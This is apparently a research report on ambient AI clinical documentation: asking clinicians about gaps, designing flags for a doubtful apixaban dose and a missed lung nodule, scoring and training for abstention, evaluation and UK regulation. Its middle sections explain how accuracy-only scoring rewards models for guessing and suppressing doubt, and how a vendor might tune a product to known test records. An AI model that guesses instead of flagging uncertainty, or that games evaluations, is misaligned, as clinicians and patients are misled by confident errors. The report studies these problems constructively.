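In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon (October 2026) describe a system that drafts a clinical note and asks the clinician about gaps in it. The system asks one question of at most 20 words, updates the draft with the answer, and then asks another question or stops.

To find out why facts go missing, the team first compared AI drafts from 3,000 real primary care visits with the clinicians' own notes. A language model then assigned a cause to each missing fact.

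| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% |
| It was visible or measured in the room, but nobody said it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the draft left it out | 14.9% |
| The conversation only implied it | 11.2% |
| The clinician used everyday words for something specific | 2.6% |
| The transcription garbled it | 0.8% |
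| Other | 5.6% |

The shares are approximate because no clinician checked these categories case by case, but they still suggest which gaps the assistant should ask about. The assistant can look up what is in the chart and reread the transcript for anything it left out of the note. Only the clinician can supply an examination finding that nobody mentioned. By the team's count, a short question to the clinician could fill about 47% of the gaps.

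In the experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the notes, asked the questions and played the clinician. The table shows the average share of the reference note's facts that the draft contained.

| Transcripts | No questions | Up to one | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visits | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| Simulated visits, intact | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Simulated visits, some remarks deleted | 61.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
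| Simulated visits, some facts made vague | 67.7% | 70.5% | 74.0% |

The gain on real visits is disappointing. Completeness rose by less than two percentage points, though it could in principle have risen by about 25 if clinicians could fill 47% of the gaps. A real clinician would probably do no better, because the simulated one could see the reference note and a real one may be busy or misremember.

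One reason may be that the system often stopped early, asking far fewer questions than the limits allowed. Another is that the simulated clinician could use at most five words per answer, too few to report the ten findings a physical examination can produce. A short form or a reminder to describe the findings aloud would probably work better for examinations than a series of questions.

Across notes and billing codes, about 9% of the 21,309 questions also made the result worse. In 39% of these cases, the system had asked about something already settled. In 40%, the system revised its output even though the answer contained nothing new, and in 32% the answer added detail that the source didn't support. So after the physician answers a question about apixaban, the assistant should change only the apixaban line. If the physician answers "no change", it shouldn't change the draft at all.

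Almost all of the gain in the notes' completeness came from easy questions, which asked for a yes or no or a single fact. Improving the billing codes took harder questions with several options, but the codes also improved much more, from a score of 31.4 to 44.3 on real visits. A vendor could therefore be tempted to take up the physician's attention with questions that raise revenue. Hospitals should keep those questions separate from ones about doses and follow-up, or physicians may start dismissing both.

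### How to ask without suggesting the answer

Hospitals have long sent physicians written questions about unclear records, mainly to support billing codes. *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), from AHIMA and ACDIS, two US associations for people who manage health records, has detailed rules for these questions and for automated prompts. The rules concern diagnoses, but several would improve a question about a dose.

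- The question should give the location of each fact in the record.
- It should report the finding and leave the interpretation to the physician, so it would give a heart rate of 120 and not "tachycardia".
- The title shouldn't suggest an answer. "Respiratory status" is acceptable, but "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" isn't.
- No answer option should have bold type, an arrow or a highlight.
- The physician must be able to give an answer that isn't on the list.

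AHIMA and ACDIS prefer multiple-choice questions to open ones, whose answers can be hard to interpret. They reserve yes-or-no questions mostly for confirming something already in the record. "Is apixaban 2.5 mg correct?" would be a poor question because it offers only one dose, and a tired physician may simply agree.

### Two flags for the invented patient

A poor flag for the apixaban might read: "Warning: apixaban dose may be incorrect. Change to 5 mg twice daily? Accept / Dismiss." It gives no reason and recommends a dose that nobody chose. Neither button fits a physician who wants to keep 2.5 mg for another week. A poor flag for the nodule might read: "This summary may be missing important imaging findings. Please review." The physician would have to reread every scan report from the stay to act on it.

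The better versions have the same parts in the same order.

| | Apixaban | Lung nodule |
|---|---|---|
| **Item** | Apixaban, dose after discharge | Lung nodule on CT |
| **In the draft** | Dose left blank | Not mentioned |
| **Sources** | Home medication list: 5 mg twice daily. Day 3: creatinine 1.6 mg/dL, dose cut to 2.5 mg twice daily. Today: creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, order still 2.5 mg twice daily. | CT report from this stay: lung nodule, needs follow-up |
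| **Unknown** | No decision about the discharge dose in the notes or orders searched | No follow-up order, referral or appointment in the records searched |
| **Question** | Which dose should the patient take at home? | What follow-up should the summary list? |
| **Answers** | 2.5 mg twice daily; 5 mg twice daily; other dose or plan; not decided yet (who will decide, and by when?) | Scan or referral (what, when, and who arranges it?); none needed (reason); other; not decided yet (who will decide, and by when?) |
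| **Reference** | US label: 2.5 mg twice daily if two of three apply (age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more). Patient: 78, 58 kg, 1.1 mg/dL. | Link to the CT report |

The draft leaves the apixaban dose blank because a physician who overlooked the flag would otherwise sign for 2.5 mg. The label's criteria come last because AHIMA and ACDIS allow reference criteria at the end of a question if the criteria don't point to a preferred answer. The flag's claim covers only the notes and orders that the system searched, since a pharmacist may have settled the dose in a phone call or the search may have missed a note.

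The physician's answer then becomes ordinary text, such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, increased from 2.5 mg at discharge". A physician who is worried about the patient's kidneys might instead enter "2.5 mg twice daily, repeat creatinine in one week, then review dose". This entry still contains doubt, but it is now the physician's clinical doubt and comes with a plan, and the primary care physician needs to see it.

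The flag shouldn't remain in the summary that the patient and the next clinicians receive, but the hospital should keep a copy of it with the physician's answer. AHIMA and ACDIS require a question to a physician to be either part of the permanent health record or retrievable from the hospital's business records. A copy would also let the hospital check later whether the physician saw the conflict.

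### Beside the line or in a list?

The apixaban flag clearly belongs next to the blank dose, but the draft has no line about the nodule to attach a flag to. Bedi and colleagues handle omissions by marking the source text, which works for a conversation of 38 remarks. For a hospital stay with dozens of notes, the physician would have to open the right report to find the mark.

A short list of open items solves this. It could sit at the top of the draft, with separate entries for the nodule and the apixaban. Clicking on an entry would take the physician to where the answer belongs in the note, which for the nodule would be the follow-up plan. The list entry and the mark in the text should be the same flag shown in two places, so that the physician has to answer only once. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether physicians read such lists, but a list behind a tab or button is probably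 easier to ignore than one that is already open.

The system should also raise a flag while someone can still act on it. Bedi and colleagues suggest preparing flags for long records before the physician begins the review, because the checks take time to run. A tool that writes a new draft every morning could show the team the apixaban question on the first ward round after the creatinine recovers. If the question first appears at sign-off, the physician may have to call the pharmacy when the patient is about to leave.

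### Which flags should block signing?

A system can refuse to accept a signature until the physician has answered a flag. This makes the flag hard to overlook, but it also interrupts physicians for false alarms, so a hospital should reserve it for a few kinds of item. These should be items where an error could harm the patient before another clinician is likely to check it, where the physician can answer the flag on the spot, and where the hospital's own data show that such flags are usually right.

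| Block signing | Show, but don't block |
|---|---|
| A blank dose, drug name or allergy field | A line with low model confidence and no other evidence against it |
| Conflicting doses of a high-risk drug at discharge | A small difference in certainty between draft and source |
| A finding that needs follow-up, with no plan in the record | A possible omission that wouldn't change the patient's care |

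Blocking signing when a note has blanks has the strongest precedent, since AHDI already expects physicians to resolve blanks before they sign. The other two blocks are based on judgments about risk. No study seems to have tested whether flags that block signing prevent errors in AI-drafted notes.

A block also needs an option for physicians who can't yet answer. A physician who had to choose between 2.5 mg and 5 mg before a cardiologist called back would have to guess. AHIMA and ACDIS let physicians answer "unable to determine" when the data are insufficient, and hospitals can then pass the question to someone else. A discharge summary should allow "not decided yet" in the same way. The physician would enter who will decide and a date, and the summary would include both. For a drug like apixaban, the patient still needs a dose that evening, so the physician would also have to enter an interim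 dose.

Blocking can ensure that the physician responds, but not that the physician thinks about the answer. According to Medical Economics, Wachter's hospital has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Forcing physicians to scroll to the end wouldn't confirm it either. A required question gives somewhat better evidence if the system doesn't preselect an answer. If nearly every physician picks the first option within two seconds, the hospital should suspect that they are clicking to get past the block.

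A prompt that appears at signing may also come too late. If the physician signs the summary the day after the invented patient goes home, the patient will already have taken her evening apixaban from whatever list she received. For discharge medications, the system should show the question when the physician writes the discharge prescription, then copy the answer into the summary.

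## How can flagging be trained and tested?

A model will learn to flag a doubtful dose only if a flag scores better than a wrong guess during training, and most training and scoring today doesn't work that way. Researchers have trained clinical models to make fewer unsupported statements and to state how confident they are. But no one seems to have published work on training a documentation assistant to flag the right items and no others. A hospital can still test a product for this by having physicians review drafts made from records with planted conflicts and gaps, and from clean versions of the same records. The most important result is how many errors remain in the signed notes.

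### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example in which models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI made two of the models in the next table. The table's last two rows apply two scoring rules to the published results.

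| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The same arithmetic applies to a dose. Suppose a correct dose scores 1, a flag scores 0 and a wrong dose scores −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, stating the dose scores p − c(1 − p) on average. That beats the flag only when

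p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong dose carries no penalty, the model should always state a dose, however unlikely it is to be right. If the penalty c is 9, the model should state a dose only when that dose has more than a 90% chance of being right.

This rule has a loophole, because a model that flagged every line would never lose a point. The score therefore needs a charge for needless flags, say k points for each flag on a dose the model would have got right. A flag now scores −kp on average, so stating the dose is better when

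p > c / (1 + c + k).

With c at 9, a 1-point penalty for a needless flag lowers the threshold from 90% to 82%, and a 5-point penalty lowers it to 60%. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability that the physician would send the invented patient home on apixaban 2.5 mg. It should flag the dose if the penalty is 1 point, but state 2.5 mg if the penalty is 5.

Someone has to choose these numbers. Kalai and colleagues write that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on how people use the model. A hospital's problem is narrower, so it could set a high c for anticoagulants and a low one for vitamins.

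Scoring rules also depend on the model knowing how likely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even when declining was the better choice. Newer models may judge their chances better, and a documentation assistant can consult a record instead of relying on memory.

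Kalai and colleagues also tried having the model answer twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the model more trustworthy.

### What clinical training rewards

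Training for clinical notes usually doesn't reward systems for flagging missing information either. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a system trained to match the medical concepts in a reference note, because the competition it entered would score it that way. Leaving a dose blank with a sensible question beside it would probably not raise that score.

Other projects also reward models for writing notes that the source supports. *ASCRIBE* (2026) trains models to write Thai clinical notes, with separate rewards for individual facts, clinical significance, format, completeness and support in the transcript. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) rewards both completeness and support. A GPT-5 evaluation found fewer omissions and hallucinations in the trained model's notes.

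Rewarding a model for statements supported by the record gives it less incentive to make up a dose. But this reward would also count the invented patient's 2.5 mg as correct, because the last hospital order supports it. None of these rewards clearly gives a model credit for pointing out that nobody decided on the discharge dose.

Training a model on human ratings can make it less likely to flag doubt. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their choices learn the same preference.

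### Preference training with a hallucination detector

Preference training gives a model pairs of answers to the same request and makes it more likely to write the better one. People usually choose the better answer, but *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic hallucination detector instead. The models turned hospital courses from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, into plain-language discharge instructions.

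1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, writes instructions from the hospital course.
2. A detector marks statements that the hospital course doesn't support. The team tried one that compares medical terms in the two texts, and another that gives a language model written rules about errors.
3. The model corrects or removes the marked text, and the detector checks the new version. This repeats until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a set number of rounds.
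4. The first and revised versions become a pair, with the revised version as the better answer.
5. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write like the revised versions, so it no longer needs the detector when drafting.

Clinicians then counted hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each text. Their count included contradictions of the hospital course, which this report calls inaccuracies.

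| Method | Errors counted |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 29 |
| Trained to imitate clinicians' own instructions | 57 |
| Revising its draft without a detector | 31 |
| Revising its draft with a detector | 22 |
| Preference training on the pairs | 15 |

Preference training roughly halved the errors without lowering clinicians' quality ratings. Training the model to imitate clinicians nearly doubled the errors, probably because clinicians had written things they knew from outside the hospital course. The model learned to add similar details without the information behind them.

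The totals are small. Unsupported medical conditions fell from eight to three, but contradictions stayed at eight and made up more than half of the remaining errors. A dose that conflicts with the source would be a contradiction, so this version of the method may do little to reduce the errors that matter most in a medication list.

The method also trains the model to correct or delete doubtful text rather than flag it. If the detector marked "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, resumed after kidney function recovered", the revised version might say 2.5 mg or drop the line. Either way, the physician would see no sign that the dose needed a decision.

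A developer could adapt the method by treating an answer with a blank dose and a flag as the better one. The training set would also need pairs in which the record establishes the dose and the better answer has no flag, or the model might learn to flag everything. The detector would also have to recognize when a decision is missing. If it accepted the last order as sufficient support, the model would learn to leave the apixaban line unchanged.

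### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to train the model to attach a confidence score to each statement. The system can then use these scores to decide what to flag. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) did this with MedGemma 4B, a small medical model that writes reports from chest X-rays. After each sentence, the model gave a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the team converted to a probability. The training reward was proportional to the logarithm of that probability if the sentence was correct, and to the logarithm of one minus the probability if it was wrong.

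This reward is highest on average when the stated confidence matches how often the sentences are right. For example, if sentences of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, the average reward before scaling is −0.67 for stating 60% confidence, −0.98 for stating 90%, and −0.87 for stating 30%. The training adjusted only the confidence scores, so the quality of the reports stayed about the same.

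The scores became better calibrated but still did not identify errors very well. The average gap between confidence and correctness fell from 0.44 to 0.24 for sentences. It fell from 0.64 to 0.11 for whole reports, but a whole-report score doesn't show a physician which sentence to check. The radiologist's report supported about 42% of the model's sentences overall and 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8. By these figures, flagging every sentence with a confidence below 6 would mark about 27% of sentences and catch only about a third of the unsupported ones.

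Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging low-confidence sentences for review because removing them also removed correct findings. This is a reason not to correct drafts silently, at least when the detector is unreliable.

Outside clinical notes, researchers have tried rewards closer to the calculation above. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions from documents, and aims to discourage both wrong answers and needless use of "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining to answer could reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. These results suggest that developers could tune a penalty for needless flags, but a wrong answer to a question is easier to score than a decision missing from a hospital record.

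AI developers have begun to include uncertainty in their medical tests. The accuracy criteria in OpenAI's HealthBench include whether a reply acknowledges uncertainty, according to TechRound. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that a newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers writing and documentation, and that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on it. But a hospital can't tell from a high overall score how often a model would flag an undecided dose, or how often it would flag one the record had settled.

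### What clinicians' edits can teach

Every edited draft shows what a clinician wanted changed, so vendors have a large supply of possible training data. But an error that nobody corrected looks the same in the data as text the physician approved. If the invented patient's physician overlooks the apixaban line and signs, the data will contain 2.5 mg as an accepted dose, and training on it would make the same mistake more likely.

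The UC Davis and NYU studies showed why few edits are weak evidence of a good draft. Clinicians also make many edits for reasons other than correcting errors. In the interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 17 of 30 clinicians described editing to protect the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidence standards, and 26 mentioned professional style or making the note quicker to review. One oncologist needed more detail about consent than anyone would naturally say to a patient, because billing required it. A model trained on all these edits could learn to write notes to meet billing requirements.

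Some edits show that the model should have expressed doubt. One clinician complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". An edit that restores "possibly" is a good training example because the transcript contains the word the model dropped.

Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from unfiltered edits. Real edits aren't publicly available, so they had GPT-5.5 simulate them by revising drafts from three small models to match the hospital course a physician had written for each stay. The data covered 5,821 stays.

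After training on these edited versions, the models included more of what physicians had written, but their summaries had less support in the record. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The team then had GPT-5.5 find and undo edits the record didn't support before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy.

Nurse practitioners compared the results for ten stays, judging only how well the record supported them. They preferred the untrained model to the one trained on raw edits in eight stays, and rated the model trained on filtered edits at least as good as the untrained one in nine. The filter's judgments about support matched clinicians' on only 78% of edits to one model's drafts. Real edits may also be messier than simulated ones.

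The discarded edits could still help train the model to flag doubt. If a physician changes 2.5 mg to 5 mg and the record contains no decision about the dose, the edit shows where the assistant should have asked. The model should then be trained to leave the dose blank and ask for it, because training it to write "5 mg" would teach it to guess. Jeong and colleagues did not try this.

Physicians' answers to flags would be better data than edits, because each answer concerns a known question. However, they provide no information about errors the system never flagged.

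### Physician-chosen facts in MedFactEval

Before testing flags, a hospital needs to know how good the drafts are. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the facts a physician considers essential.

1. A senior physician reads the original discharge summary and picks three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up action. A language model can suggest candidates.
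2. Ten checking models each decide whether the AI draft contains each fact, and the majority decides. They also check whether the draft contradicts the fact.
3. The system produces a report with the scores and the common reasons for failure.

The Stanford team tried this on 30 stays of 2 to 14 days, which gave 90 facts. Seven physicians checked the same drafts, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. On GPT-4o's drafts, the ten models agreed with that vote at a kappa of 0.81. An individual physician's average agreement with the majority of the other six was 0.67. On DeepSeek-R1's drafts, the models' kappa was 0.75. The checking models therefore seem at least as reliable as one physician for this narrow task.

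The test can show whether a change to the drafting process helps. GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts with a single prompt and 65% with MedAgentBrief, which goes through the notes one at a time. The checking models also caught a draft that said a patient had started apixaban when the patient had switched to it from another anticoagulant, fondaparinux. Without that detail, the next physician wouldn't know the patient's treatment history.

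However, the checking models look only for the facts on the list. If the original summary left out the invented patient's nodule, a physician choosing facts from that summary would probably leave it out too. MedFactEval also gives no credit for flags, so a draft that left the apixaban dose blank and flagged the gap might score the same as one that never mentioned apixaban.

Grolleau and colleagues suggest using the method during routine care. The physician would name a few critical facts, and the checking models would look for them in the draft. Choosing the facts before reading the draft could also help because the physician would have to think about what the patient needs before seeing a plausible plan.

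### A test for the flags themselves

A test of flagging needs cases where a flag is clearly right and similar cases where it is clearly wrong. Without the second kind, a system that flags every anticoagulant could get a perfect detection rate. The invented patient's record could provide several cases.

| Version of the record | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Nobody has decided on the discharge dose of apixaban | Leave the dose blank and flag it |
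| A discharge note and order both give 5 mg twice daily | Write 5 mg twice daily, no flag |
| The discharge note gives 5 mg, but the order gives 2.5 mg | Flag the conflict |
| The CT report mentions a nodule, and nobody has arranged follow-up | Flag the missing plan |
| The CT report mentions a nodule, and the follow-up scan is booked | List the scan, no flag |

Clinicians should read each complete record to confirm the correct response, because a deleted decision may still appear in another note. This problem arose when facts were deleted for the omission benchmark. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that researchers can't properly score the answer "I cannot know this" unless they have established that the information is missing. It also tests whether models still decline when a clinician urgently asks for a number. A documentation test could include a physician who tells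 the assistant to "just fill in the dose".

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removes key details from some medical questions and adds misleading ones to others. Misleading details, such as an old apixaban dose from an earlier admission, would also be useful for training and testing flagging in clinical notes.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the choice of judge changed how safe a model appeared, including when the judge came from the same provider. A hospital should therefore score flagging with a judge model from a different company and have clinicians review a sample of its decisions.

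The first stage tests the system alone and measures its detection rate and false-alarm rate. With 100 planted problems, a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If a system raised no flags on 100 clean records, its true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%.

In the second stage, testers give physicians the drafts, some with flags and some without, and measure what the physicians correct. The figures in this table are invented, except for 35%, which is the highest catch rate for any planted error in the patient-message experiment.

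| | No flags | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the system flags | None | 80% | 60% |
| Flagged errors that physicians correct | None | 50% | 80% |
| Unflagged errors that physicians correct | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Errors left in 100 faulty notes | 65 | 55 | 42 |

System A detects more errors, but System B leaves fewer in the signed notes because physicians act on more of its flags. But if physicians relied on System B so much that they corrected only 10% of the errors it missed, 48 errors would remain instead of 42.

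The test should also count the correct lines that physicians change because of a false alarm, and measure the time they spend. Physicians shouldn't know which drafts contain errors or how many there are.

Most drafts in this stage should contain no errors, because physicians who find an error in every second draft will stay unusually alert. This makes the test expensive, since with an error in one draft out of twenty, 100 planted errors require 2,000 reviews, or 50 from each of 40 physicians. A hospital that can't afford this could run the first stage itself and ask the vendor for results from the second.

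### After launch

A test before launch can't show how physicians will treat the flags six months later, or what an update will change. Axios' *Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting* (2025) describes a Duke University framework that combines human evaluation, automated scoring and simulation to monitor AI models over time. To monitor flagging, a hospital would also need data on how physicians respond to the flags.

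The share of unedited notes is easy to collect, but a sudden rise could mean either that the drafts improved or that physicians are reading them less carefully. The hospital should also check how many notes the figure covers, since in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the vendor's editing data covered only about one note in eight.

When physicians dismiss a high proportion of flags, the rate is hard to interpret until reviewers check a sample of the dismissed flags, as with overridden medication alerts. If the reviewers disagree with the dismissals, physicians are overlooking real problems, and removing the flags would make matters worse.

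Neither measure can find an error that both the system and the physician missed. To find those errors, clinicians have to compare a random sample of signed notes, including notes without flags, with their source records. Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If 1% of signed notes contained a dangerous dose error, an audit of 100 notes would find none about 37% of the time. The hospital could audit more of the notes where an error would do the most harm, such as discharge summaries that list an anticoagulant, but should keep a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

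The hospital should repeat the first stage of the test whenever the drafting model, checking model or prompt changes. CARE's flag counts rose sharply when a different model wrote the drafts, so a threshold that worked before an update can fail after it. Running the old and new versions on the same records would show which flags had appeared or disappeared. The test also needs some new records, because a vendor that has seen the old ones may have tuned its product to them.

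Vendors don't always announce updates, and Fox and colleagues could not find out which version of each scribe they had tested. A hospital could run the same few test records through its scribe every week and investigate any change in the flags. It should also ask the vendor to log the model version with every draft.

### Should a hospital plant errors in live work?

A hospital could occasionally put a deliberate error in a real draft and see whether the physician catches it. This would measure attention under real time pressure, which a simulation can only approximate. It would also provide a known number of errors. Physicians who expect an occasional test might also read more carefully.

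But a planted wrong dose could reach a patient. Removing it at sign-off wouldn't be enough, because a physician may act on a draft before signing it. The Stanford physicians received new drafts every morning, so one could have read a planted dose on the ward round and repeated it to a nurse or pharmacist. Planted errors could also make physicians distrust sound drafts, or take up time they need for patients. No study seems to have tried planting errors in AI-drafted notes, so there is no evidence that the benefits outweigh these risks.

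Testing physicians on real patients' notes seems too risky for doses, allergies and follow-up plans. Using simulated patients in a separate training system is safer, although physicians will know they are being tested.

A hospital could also measure attention without planting errors. For low-risk items, the system could hold back a flag until the physician clicks to sign, then show it before the signature takes effect. This would reveal whether the physician had already fixed the problem unaided, and let them correct it if they hadn't. The hospital could then measure how often physicians catch real errors, though only those the system detects. The method would be unsuitable for the apixaban dose, which the team needs to settle well before the patient leaves.

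## What do regulators and professional bodies ask for?

Nearly all regulators and professional bodies want a clinician to review an AI draft before anyone relies on it. They say much less about how a product should help the clinician find errors, and none seems to have set rules for flagging a doubtful dose or a missing finding. In Great Britain, a tool that only drafts a discharge summary now generally falls outside medical device law, so clinicians and hospitals are mostly responsible for catching its mistakes.

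### When is a drafting tool a medical device?

Under British law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The law sorts devices into classes by risk. Manufacturers can self-certify software devices in Class I, the lowest class, but an independent body has to certify those in Class IIa or above.

On July 29, 2026, the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explained how this applies to ambient scribes and related tools. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these six.

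| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarizes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary, which may draw on the patient's record, for the clinician to edit | No |
| Shows checks for potentially missing data, which the clinician accepts or rejects | No |
| Offers "generated insights", such as suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarizes, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
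| Decides which follow-up tests are necessary and orders them without the clinician | Yes |

In the MHRA's guidance, all the examples of products that aren't medical devices include review by a clinician. But the guidance doesn't cover the safe use of products outside device law, so the MHRA doesn't ask their makers to show that clinicians can find the errors in a draft.

The guidance has no legal force of its own, although the regulations it interprets do. It ended a stricter approach from April 2025, when NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, took a much broader view of what counted as a device. York (2026), whose firm sells advice on device regulation, writes in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* that suppliers then rushed to register their scribes, and that those whose products only document and summarize can now deregister.

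Doctors' organizations objected to the change. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* describes scribes as "inference machines" because they decide what is important enough to include. Leaving the invented patient's lung nodule out of a summary can affect her care as much as a bad recommendation could. The MHRA holds that software can produce a document useful for clinical decisions without itself having a medical purpose.

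The college also warns that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. The MHRA's examples support this, since one scribe counts as a device only because of its manufacturer's claims.

Class I registration never required an outside assessment, so the change removes less protection than it may seem to. But device manufacturers must legally monitor their products after sale, and the maker of a scribe that isn't a device has no such duty under device law.

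### Could a flag make the tool a device?

The MHRA's example of a check for missing data should reassure vendors that want to add flags. The flag for the invented patient's nodule would probably fit the example, since it repeats a finding from the CT report and prompts the physician to specify what follow-up the summary should list. However, the example covers only products that aren't meant to "derive or recommend any new information" that would influence a clinical decision.

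The apixaban flag is harder to classify. Both doses and both creatinine values are already in the record, and the label's criteria are reference information, which software can often display without counting as a medical device. But the system also infers that the reason for the lower dose no longer applies, and a regulator could regard that as new information. A button that offered to change the dose to 5 mg would come much closer to recommending treatment.

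None of the nine examples settles this case. A cautious vendor might therefore leave out the dose check to avoid device regulation. A hospital that wants the check should ask the vendor to explain in writing why its product is or isn't a device.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, whose third version came out on the same day as the MHRA's guidance, adds to the confusion. It asks suppliers to minimize the risk that users will instruct a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't a registered device. The phrase may refer to questions the clinician should have asked, not to facts missing from the draft, but a vendor could read it either way. A box in the document also still describes summarizing with generative AI as likely to make a product a device, which contradicts the MHRA. Hospitals should follow the MHRA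 on classification, since it enforces the law.

### What NHS England expects of hospitals

Some safety duties apply whether or not a tool is a medical device. NHS suppliers have to follow the clinical safety standard DCB0129. Hospitals have a matching standard, DCB0160, which involves a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

Many organizations don't meet these standards. The BMJ Group reports on an early 2025 survey of 211 NHS organizations, which used 14,848 digital health tools in total. About 70% of the tools had no documented safety assurance, and only 17% had full assurance. The survey covered all kinds of digital tools, so the rate for AI scribes could be better or worse. On average, each organization had one full-time clinical safety officer to oversee safety assurance.

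NHS England's guidance on AI scribes tells hospitals to make sure users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. It lists automation bias as a risk and asks hospitals to train staff, audit notes, and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from the head of digital services at NHS England and the head of the MHRA, sets out further expectations for hospital chief executives. It says that users remain responsible for checking the output. Boards should consider automation bias, and their contracts should let them monitor the product's performance, including when the vendor updates the AI model. This advice is useful for any hospital, but it affects a vendor only if the hospital gets these terms into the contract.

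Neither the letter nor the guidance has much on how the product should support the review. NHS England does ask for "straightforward methods" of finding and correcting errors that don't slow clinicians down much, and it suggests asking whether users can see the transcript. But it sets no requirements for marking doubtful lines, linking statements to their sources or allowing enough time for review, so a vendor could argue that a plain text box with an edit button is enough.

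More usefully, the MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce known risks, such as hallucination, through product design or other protective measures before they consider warnings. By that standard, leaving the invented patient's apixaban dose blank until the physician chooses one is better than showing a banner that reminds physicians that AI makes mistakes.

### Doctors' concerns about the NHS discharge tool

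NHS England developed a documentation assistant for discharge summaries with Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, on the Federated Data Platform, a national NHS data system. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) describes it as a Class I device that uses Claude and ChatGPT models, with NHS England as the legal manufacturer.

In September 2025, an advisory group that included doctors' and patients' organizations saw a demonstration of an AI-drafted summary. The minutes, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), record that the draft had clear references to the clinical notes. Members still worried that omissions could affect later care, and one GP questioned whether Class I was the appropriate classification. The group also heard that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, wanted AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable.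 NHS England's team replied that clinicians remained in charge of the summary and that it was still discussing classification with the MHRA.

*Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (Digital Health News, March 2026) made those concerns public. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the Royal College of General Practitioners, asked for an independent evaluation before any wider rollout, with high-pressure settings included and the findings published in full. The BMA was concerned about the speed of the rollout, even though NHS England had assured it that a person would sign off every summary.

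The article's information about the MHRA talks also came from the September minutes, so it didn't show where the talks stood in March. Digital Health News asked NHS England and the trust for comment but published no reply from either.

### NHS England's replies

*Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (NHS England, 2026) records the answers that NHS England's team gave the group in April 2026. When asked about regulation, the team called the tool a Class I device and said that NHS England's own regulatory affairs team had confirmed this in January 2025. The team had also discussed it with the MHRA. Eight months after that confirmation, however, the team had described talks on classification as continuing, and the minutes don't include an explanation.

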